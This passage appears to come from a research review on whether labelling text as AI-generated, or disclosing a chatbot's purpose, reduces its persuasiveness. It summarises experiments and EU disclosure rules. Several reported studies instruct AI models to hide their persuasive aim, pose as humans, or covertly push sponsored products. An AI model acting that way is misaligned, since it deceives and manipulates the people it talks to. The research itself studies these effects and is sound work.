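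Gallegos and colleagues tested these possibilities in an experiment. In June 2024, they had GPT-4o write one message on each of four subjects: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, and social media platforms' liability. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), one message argued that colleges should pay their athletes and another that geoengineering is too risky. The researchers told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements, and corrected its factual errors by hand.

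The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which few people have firm views. A label can reduce persuasion only if the message would otherwise persuade people, so this choice made any effect of the label easier to detect.

In July 2024, each of the 1,601 participants read one message and rated their support for its position before and after reading it. One group saw a label attributing the message to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another saw a label attributing it to a human expert trained in U.S. policy, and a third saw no label. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it.

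Support shifted by 9.74 points on average. The study had no control group, so persuasion may not explain all of this shift, but that should not distort the comparison between the labels.

| Comparison | Difference in attitude change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label | 0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 points | −3.74 to 0.10 |
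| AI label against no label, without people who disbelieved their label | −0.09 points | −1.96 to 1.78 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how confident people were in their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

Comparing the AI label with no label is the best guide to what a labelling rule would do, because human-written text would normally stay unlabelled. The comparison with a human label is a better test of whether readers care about the author, since 31% of those who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message.

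The gap between the AI and human labels grew and came close to statistical significance when the researchers removed people who disbelieved their label. But they removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Some people may have doubted that an expert wrote the message because it didn't impress them. Removing them would make the human label look more effective than it was.

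The team planned the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The width of the interval implies that it had slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a 2-point difference and less than a 20% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. The results are therefore strong evidence that labelling messages like these as AI-generated does not halve their persuasive effect, but the study could easily have missed a reduction of a tenth. Gallegos and colleagues note that even small effects may matter across a large population, for instance in an election.

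Older readers were a possible exception. Among them, the AI label reduced the shift in attitudes by 3.13 points compared with the human label (interval 0.46 to 5.80), about a third of the average effect. The researchers found no such difference for the other four background characteristics they tested, which were prior knowledge, experience with AI, education and party. The age result was only just significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.044), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

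The label's wording is a more serious limitation. "Expert AI model" is flattering, whereas a label on a website or leaflet would more likely just say that the text is AI-generated. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of the AI. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to plainer or more sceptical labels.

### Lower ratings of texts and authors

Many studies that ask people to rate a text or its author find that an AI label lowers the ratings. Two early examples are from 2023. Gallegos and colleagues cite the first, a study of pro-vaccination messages by Karinshak and others, as evidence that people prefer public health messages from humans. In the second, Palmer and Spirling studied political arguments, and they write in their title that language models can argue convincingly "but humans dislike AI authors".

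Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, measured the penalty in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first experiment, each person saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the other half. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or how likely they would be to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. A label saying "false" lowered them by 9.33 points.

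When the headlines had no labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones on a six-point scale.

The second experiment suggests that readers objected to what they imagined the AI had done. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the headlines. The label lowered ratings when there was no definition or when the definition said that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not lower ratings when the definition said that an AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. People who see a label without a definition therefore seem to assume that no human was involved.

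A label may also change how readers judge a headline unusually easily, because a headline makes a claim without giving reasons and readers have little besides the source to judge it by. In contrast, the policy messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment came with evidence that readers could weigh.

The penalty can be larger when readers judge the writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 Japanese participants read texts such as a political speech, an encyclopedia entry and a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated the supposed author, were told that an AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, and rated the author again. An AI had written all of the texts, so the researchers could vary the stated percentage freely.

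The higher the percentage, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable readers found the author, and the less they wanted future contact. Ratings of trust, caring and likeability fell most for personal letters. One participant wrote of an AI-assisted apology, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

Some people did not object to the use of AI. The most common explanation in participants' comments (183 of 929) was that it seemed appropriate, and people who knew more about AI were more tolerant. The study's design probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary label, because participants first formed an impression of a human writer and then had it corrected, which may feel like discovering a deception. Being asked the same questions again right after the disclosure could also make them think their answers should change. The study did not measure whether the political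 speech changed anyone's political views.

An AI label may even make false information more credible. In an experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written them in the style of Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Each post appeared with or without a red notice that it was AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of the false ones.

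The researchers suggest that the notice made false claims seem more objective, and that readers doubted an AI could explain correct science well. They also think Chinese readers' generally favourable view of AI may have contributed.

A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had picked accurate posts that a pilot group found credible and false posts that it found implausible. If readers became less certain, their ratings of both kinds of post would move towards the middle of the scale, as happened in the experiment. Altay and Gilardi, with far more participants, found that the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike. It is too early to conclude that AI labels generally help misinformation. The Chinese experiment also measured credibility, not whether anyone changed their views or behaviour.

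### Consumers, clicks and purchases

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results on how consumers react to AI, from 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to humans, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.29.

The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, is much wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular label.

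The studies, published between 2002 and 2023, also cover much more than writing, including robots, algorithms and assistants in fields from investing to healthcare. They are indirect evidence about labels on persuasive text, but two of their patterns are relevant here.

AI did 0.27 standard deviations worse than human experts but about as well as human non-experts. A reader's reaction to learning that an AI wrote a leaflet may therefore depend on who they would otherwise have thought wrote it.

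Second, people's feelings about AI were more negative than their judgements of it. In results from 2020 onwards, the difference was almost zero for judgements such as competence (0.02) but not for feelings (−0.17). *Not all AI is created equal* also reports smaller effects in more realistic studies. That conclusion is less certain, because field settings, real payoffs and measured behaviour did not significantly change the effect when the researchers tested each one separately.

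Advertising provides some evidence about behaviour. In a field study of online display adverts, fully AI-generated adverts got 19% more clicks than human-made ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third* reports that disclosure cut clicks by 31.5%. If that reduction applied in full to these AI-generated adverts, labelled ones would get about 18% fewer clicks than human-made ones (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82).

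Labels have done less harm on other adverts than on those picture adverts. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video adverts with 900 Americans. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports no significant decline in brand choice, memory of the advert or how much people liked it. But the participants were split between four labels and an unlabelled version, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

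Clicks also don't measure whether people changed their minds. If a label makes people scroll past an advert, it reduces the advert's reach, but the sales pitch might be just as persuasive to people who read it. For a campaign that pays for adverts, a loss of reach could matter as much as a loss of persuasion, but experiments that make everyone read the message cannot measure it.

A large experiment with written text shows how hard it is to infer persuasion from sales. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with an Asian website that sells cars for about $62,000 on average. From November 2024 to August 2025, they randomly varied the summaries of customer reviews that 152,634 shoppers saw. Some summaries listed strengths and weaknesses, and others listed only strengths. Each kind appeared with no label, with an AI label or with a label naming a human editor.

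| Summary and label | Dealer appointments per product view | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47% | 87 |

Each of these groups had about 22,000 shoppers. When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label led to more appointments but only about half as many purchases. The researchers think shoppers assumed an AI had read very many reviews, and so took the whole summary more seriously. The strengths then persuaded them to visit a dealer, and the weaknesses later put them off buying.

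If that is right, sales fell because the label made the text, including its warnings, more persuasive. The experiment did not isolate this explanation, and the purchase counts are small. The researchers also say that the AI label increased purchases when the summary listed only strengths, but there were 87 purchases with the label and 85 without it, which is practically a tie. The increase appears only in comparison with the AI-labelled summaries that included weaknesses.

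### How a reader can doubt the author but accept the argument

An AI label can lower readers' ratings of a message without changing how much it persuades them. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of the readers, the article ended with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

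The label lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and their interest in learning more by 3.2%. Support for basic income fell by about 0.5%, which was not statistically significant.

This experiment avoids some weaknesses of Gallegos and colleagues' study. Its participants came from a random sample of British addresses, not from people who sign up for online surveys, and its label did not call the AI an expert. But everyone read the article, and nobody gave an opinion on basic income beforehand, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone. If it did not, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce. The reported p-value of 0.616 also implies an interval for the label's effect from about 2.7 points less support to 1.6 points more on a 100-point scale, so the label may still have reduced support slightly.

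One explanation for the split is that readers who cannot check an article may judge its accuracy by its author. But they can decide whether they support basic income using their own values, experience and any reasons in the article that made sense to them. Wang and colleagues suggest that policy views are also more stable than first impressions of a text, and so less likely to change after a single label.

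Labels might reduce both credibility and persuasion, with the loss of persuasion too small to detect in experiments of this size. As an invented example, suppose a message moves people 10 points and the shift is proportional to how accurate they think the message is. If a label lowers perceived accuracy from 70 to 66, the shift falls to about 9.4 points. Neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues could reliably detect a loss of 0.6 points.

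Other studies, such as Chang and colleagues' experiment with smokers, have found the same split between opinions of a source and its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A basic AI label changed none of the measured perceptions. A warning about the flattery lowered trust in the AI and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that a plain AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion in live chats.

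However, there is some evidence that labelling a text as AI-written can make it less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which labels had this effect on texts that correct health misinformation, though strong arguments partly made up for it. This fits the idea that readers rely on the author less when the text gives them good reasons.

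The penalty in ratings may shrink as people get used to AI. In a mid-2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy less among participants who first read a short explanation of the technology. The researchers had expected the explanation to strengthen the label's effect.

### Stories, testimony and emotional appeals

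An image of a flooded street is evidence that the street flooded only if a camera took it, so labelling the image as AI-generated gives viewers a direct reason to doubt the flood. In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A label on a policy argument usually doesn't give readers such a direct reason to doubt its claims.

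Personal testimony resembles the photograph more than the policy argument because it is evidence only if the event happened to someone. A reader who learns that an AI wrote "I lost my house because the insurer refused to pay" may reasonably conclude that the loss never happened. Disclosing that an AI helped a real person write the account should damage its credibility less, but readers cannot tell from a bare label which case applies.

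Research on advertising suggests that emotional messages are also less effective when people know AI wrote them. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies. In one by Kirk and Givi, customers were less loyal to companies that used AI instead of people to write emotional messages, and less willing to recommend them. These effects disappeared when the message was factual or when AI had only edited it. In another, by Baek and others, disclosing the use of AI reduced people's intention to donate. These outcomes are closer to behaviour than credibility ratings are, but most are still stated intentions, and none is a change of view on a public question.

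The experiments that measured attitudes have hardly tested messages that sound personal or human. Gallegos and colleagues used evidence and expert opinion throughout, and they expect labels to make such messages lose more of their persuasive effect. They doubt that this would matter much in practice, because a campaign that has to label its AI text has less reason to make it sound human, and because AI seems to persuade mainly with facts. The second reason is weaker for fundraising and petitions, where facts about an issue have no clear advantage over other approaches. Chang and colleagues used emotional appeals in their anti-smoking messages but did not measure views on a policy.

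It is also unclear how much an AI label would reduce a story's persuasiveness. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, used AI to turn residents' comments on a school rezoning plan into first-person stories. In an experiment, stories built around experiences earned more respect and trust than stories built around opinions, but they did not change readers' positions on diversity in education. Labelling stories like these might lower readers' respect for the narrator without changing their attitudes. To measure a loss of persuasion, researchers would need to find a story that changes minds when readers believe a person lived it, then show the same story with an AI label.

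## Telling people they are talking to an AI, and what it is trying to do

People in a live chat can be told that their partner is an AI, what it is trying to make them believe, or both. These two disclosures have had very different effects.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on who people think they are talking to. Their 955 participants each held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to be told that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", a word that suggests a human but doesn't rule out an AI. They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in its usual style or a more human one.

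Neither the description nor the style made a significant difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The researchers conclude that the AI persuaded people with facts and evidence, and that a human who could gather the same material would be as persuasive.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the description, such as a difference of 2 points, which is a fifth of the effect on conspiracy theories. The estimated gap between the two kinds of belief had a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. Comparing people by description splits the same sample into groups of roughly similar size, so the margin for that comparison should be about as wide.

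Many people also did not believe the "expert" was human. In comments at the end, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. So between 45% and 79% of them believed the description. If the description changed the group's average by 2 points, it would have changed the average among those who believed it by 2.5 to 4.4 points.

More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind. Boissin cautioned in an interview for PsyPost that the source made no difference in this setting but could in others (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

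### One chatbot under three disclosures

Boissin and colleagues had to invent a cover story. A disclosure law would instead add a notice to a chatbot that is openly an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that situation in July 2026.

Their 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the earlier levers study, so that there would be a sizeable effect for a disclosure to reduce. They told every participant that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

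The disclosure appeared outside the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot received no information about which version a person had seen:

- **No disclosure.** People saw an ordinary chat window.
- **Identity disclosure.** Before the chat, people saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which told them that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. A banner then repeated the message above and below the chat.
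- **Purpose disclosure.** The same card also warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, listed the kinds of evidence it would use, and revealed that it had orders not to mention its goal. The banner repeated the warning.

| | No disclosure | Identity | Identity and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
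| People who thought their partner was an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| People who explicitly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The identity disclosure passed the equivalence test with a bound of 3.7 points, or 0.15 of the 24.5-point standard deviation in the researchers' pilot. It would have passed with a bound as small as 2.1 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The disclosure also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

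Telling people the chatbot's purpose as well as that it was an AI reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with telling them only that it was an AI (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated shift was smaller on all 60 policies. The chatbot still seems to have persuaded people who had read its instructions, with a remaining shift of 6.3 points. But nobody had a neutral chat for comparison, so some of that shift may have had nothing to do with the chatbot's arguments.

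### Persuasion knowledge

The researchers explain the halving with the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright published in 1994. It holds that people learn from experience how persuaders work, and use that knowledge to resist when they recognise an attempt to influence them. A disclosure should therefore help people resist only if it reveals an attempt or a tactic they had not already noticed, and telling them that a chatbot is an AI reveals neither.

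Some of the results fit this account. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the purpose disclosure were 0.71 points more aware of being persuaded than those who saw only the AI label. They also scored 0.49 points higher on counterarguing (thinking of objections while reading) and rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative. Anger barely changed and stayed near the bottom of the scale. People seem to have resisted mainly by thinking critically about what they read.

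The awareness score is weak support by itself, because people who had just read that a chatbot was trying to persuade them would naturally agree that it was. The questions about counterarguing came after the final attitude measure, so the answers cannot show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift. The chat transcripts are more useful because people wrote their messages before giving their final attitudes. Phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" were about twice as common with the purpose disclosure, but most people in every group used no such phrase.

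Alternatively, people may have changed what they reported more than what they believed. Someone who has read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may not like to admit that it did. A follow-up some weeks later would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

The purpose disclosure also made people judge the campaign more harshly. They found its methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to penalise it (by 0.35 points), whereas the AI label alone had neither effect.

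### When people believe they are talking to a person

The main weakness of the identity result is that nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone who thinks they are talking to a person learns that they aren't.

To study that, researchers need participants who believe they are talking to a human. In an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, Ballot and colleagues recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes towards the vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate each of them for three rounds. They told some participants that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human partners believable, the researchers gave them detailed backgrounds, added artificial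 delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were debating a human and by about 7 among those who knew they were debating an AI. This is the clearest evidence that an AI can be more persuasive by passing for a person. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might find a machine more neutral and worry less about losing face in front of it.

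The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They could do this only in the human-label group, which lost about a third of its members, judging by the sample sizes. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade in general, in which case removing them from only that group would make the human label look more effective than it was.

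By a rough calculation, if the 87 excluded people had not changed their minds at all, including them would cut the human label's lead from 5.9 points to about 1.7. If they had moved as far as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the lead would be about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference between the excluded and retained people in age, education or initial belief, and adjusting for a difference in gender did not remove the effect. However, none of these characteristics measures how suspicious someone is.

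The two conspiracy experiments may conflict less than they seem. If believing in a human partner adds 5.9 points, and only 45% to 79% of Boissin and colleagues' expert group held that belief, the group's average would rise by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their experiment would probably have detected a difference of 4.7 points, but it could have missed one of 2.7.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons. People may care more about who is advising them on a personal subject like health, and attitudes to AI may have worsened between the two studies. Participants in their study rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so those who had just changed their minds may have rated their partner more favorably. The cover stories may also have made a student or trainee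 seem unusually neutral.

Some other evidence suggests that a human identity can help. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and others in which AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they were labelled as coming from a human expert. In 2020, Shi and others varied the identity of a chatbot that asked for charitable donations. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites donation studies as evidence that a bot's identity affects how people respond to its appeals. The donation results may not apply to current models, because chatbots before ChatGPT were much less capable.

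### What people guess

How much a disclosure can reveal depends on what people would otherwise have assumed. Their guesses differ widely between experiments:

| Experiment | What people heard about their partner | How many thought it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 debates, 2023–24 | Nothing | About 75% |
| Boissin and colleagues | An "expert" | At least 21% |
| Ballot and colleagues | A human | About a third had doubts |
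| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 | Nothing | 94% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No AI label | 98% |

The figure for the GPT-4 debates, in which about 75% of people correctly identified their opponent as an AI, overstates how well people could spot one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that people who debated another human did no better than chance when they guessed what their opponent was, so about half of them took a human for an AI.

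By contrast, Jones and colleagues' participants rarely mistook GPT-5 for a person. The study designs may explain the difference, so it does not prove that AI has become easier to spot. Jones and colleagues' participants discussed physics and logic puzzles, where a fluent and well-informed answer may reveal an AI. The GPT-4 debates limited the AI to one or two sentences at each stage, which may have made it harder to identify.

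Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask people in the expert contests to guess whether they were talking to an AI, so it is unknown how many recognised the AI that beat the debaters and canvassers. Many probably did, because its replies were long and almost instant. If so, much of the AI's lead came from conversations in which people recognised it as an AI.

In those contests, people rated the AI that wrote at human speed and length 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. Any persuasiveness it gained by seeming human was too small to make up for saying less. Because the restricted AI both seemed more human and said less, the comparison can't show how much seeming human would add on its own.

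de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, report that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. An earlier version of the paper describes 38 debates between people and AI models, on topics that the participants chose themselves. Of the 28 that used the better-performing AI, about three ended with the participant reporting a change of mind. Those numbers are too small to show how much suspicion weakens persuasion.

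Even a large study of this kind would have a problem, because researchers don't assign suspicion at random. A sceptical person may be both quicker to suspect an AI and harder to persuade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people talk to the same chatbot. The 50 trusting people each move 12 points and the 50 sceptical people each move 4, whether or not they suspect an AI. If 10 of the trusting people and 40 of the sceptical ones suspect an AI, those who suspect it move 5.6 points on average, and the others move 10.4. Suspicion appears to reduce the chatbot's effect by almost 5 points, although it didn't change how far anyone moved.

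The influence can also run the other way, if people who find arguments weak decide that a machine must have written them. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between people who thought their "expert" was human and those who suspected an AI. They give the same warning about this comparison, and it applies even though they found no significant difference.

Researchers can do better by starting from the random assignment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for the purpose disclosure, which 79.1% of the people who saw it later recalled correctly. Among people who saw only the AI label, 1.4% wrongly remembered seeing it. The purpose disclosure therefore raised recall by 77.7 percentage points. In this analysis it reduced persuasion by 6.66 points across the whole group, and dividing by the increase in recall gives the effect on people who recalled it because they had seen it:

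6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points

The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who did not recall it. If some people read it, became more careful and later forgot it, the true figure is lower. But the method does not compare people who remembered with people who forgot, so it avoids the problem in the invented example. The same approach could measure the effect of believing that one's partner is human, if researchers assigned a cover story at random and kept the people who doubted it in the analysis.

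### Which part of a purpose disclosure works

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's purpose disclosure included the chatbot's aim, its method, its exact instructions and its orders to hide the aim. Because these were disclosed together, the researchers cannot say which of them reduced persuasion. The orders to hide the aim might matter a great deal, because they show people that someone intended to deceive them.

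Two experiments with 3,208 Americans suggest that a much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a chat that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning did not describe what this particular chatbot would do.

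In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced its effect by 1.8 points. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The general warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A more specific version, which also named the position the AI would argue for, reduced it by 3.5 points. The difference between the two warnings was far from significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an added effect from naming the position.

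Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), close to the halving in the British study. That percentage may be less certain than its interval suggests. When they averaged the results in points instead, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, which would be about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the chatbot's effect varied a lot between topics.

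The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI in general. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that people became wary of political persuasion but not of AI as a whole.

A warning about motives does not always have a detectable effect. *Just the Facts*, which tested one in conversations about conspiracy theories, found none. Orchinik and Rand point out that political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a warning about one-sidedness may matter more in politics than in a dispute about facts.

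People can also be warned that the AI is politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the chat, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

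Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the AI's effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that AI models can be biased and that their developers try to correct this. There was little sign that people who read the strongest warning simply dismissed the AI. They wrote more and argued more, which resembles the extra disagreement in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chats.

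In all of these studies, people seem to have resisted persuasion more when they had reason to think that the AI, or whoever controlled it, had an agenda. Telling them that an AI may be biased by accident had less effect. This reading is tentative because no experiment has yet compared all these kinds of information directly.

### Sponsored recommendations

Disclosing a commercial motive has worked less well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. Software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

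Some people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under different instructions:

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
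| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy column shows what share of the books that people named as promoted really were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points. Even then, the AI would be far more effective than the search page at getting people to choose sponsored books.

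These labels disclosed the AI's purpose, so it is surprising that they had so little effect. This may be partly because the shoppers had little reason to resist. Someone who opposes a policy has reasons to resist a campaign for it, but a person looking for a novel may be happy with a good suggestion, whoever paid for it. The labels also didn't disclose how the AI would persuade the shoppers.

Some shoppers may not have taken in the labels. Even when labels marked the promoted books, accuracy in spotting them was only 35.1%. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups where the AI had promoted books. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen the labels.

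The AI that had to hide its sales pitch sold fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them openly under a label, probably because it could not promote them as strongly. It still sold many more than the search page did, and most people did not notice the sales pitch.

### Repeated warnings and dishonest operators

In these experiments, each person saw a disclosure before or during a single task. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. People already know "Sponsored" labels from search engines and social media, which may be another reason the labels had so little effect on the shoppers. A card that quotes a chatbot's instructions is still new, and people may stop reading it once it appears before every chat.

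A purpose disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show the real instructions because they had chosen them. A campaign could publish a bland description and use different instructions. It could also train a model to be persuasive, and then even its real instructions might look harmless. The shopping experiment suggests that people would seldom catch this, since only 14.6% of those who faced the covert sales pitch noticed any bias. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that purpose disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

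A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's avoids this problem, because a school, a news outlet or a chat platform can give it without the campaign's help. It might also reach people at the right moment. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a just-in-time warning.

But a general warning can also make people doubt an AI that is telling the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and defended the consensus among academic economists. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. A politician who dislikes what a chatbot says could use the same tactic and accuse it of bias, whether or not the accusation is true.

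Training might make people more selective. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one being trained. The exercise made them harder for an AI to persuade, yet they rated an honest hotel recommendation from an AI as more truthful and socially responsible. These ratings do not establish that people would reliably follow good advice and reject bad advice. The exercise also takes more effort than reading a warning, so it would be harder to deliver to every chatbot user.

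## What disclosure laws require

Most disclosure laws require a persuader to reveal that an AI is involved. Few require anyone to reveal what the AI is trying to achieve, although purpose disclosure has reduced persuasion more in experiments. The European Union has detailed rules in Article 50 of its AI Act and in a separate regulation on political advertising:

| Duty in EU law | What the persuadee learns | Closest experimental test |
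|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice, Article 50(1) | Their partner is an AI | Identity disclosure |
| Machine-readable marking, Article 50(2) | Nothing directly, but software can detect the mark | None |
| Label on public-interest text, Article 50(4) | An AI wrote or altered the text | AI label on a static message |
| Political advertising, Regulation 2024/900 | Who is behind an advert and why it reached them | Part of a purpose disclosure |

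Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed that July, gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the chatbot and text duties kept their original wording.

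Much of the detail below comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The chatbot notice

Article 50(1) applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer or use it under their own name. They must design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI by the time the interaction starts. This kind of identity disclosure made no measurable difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

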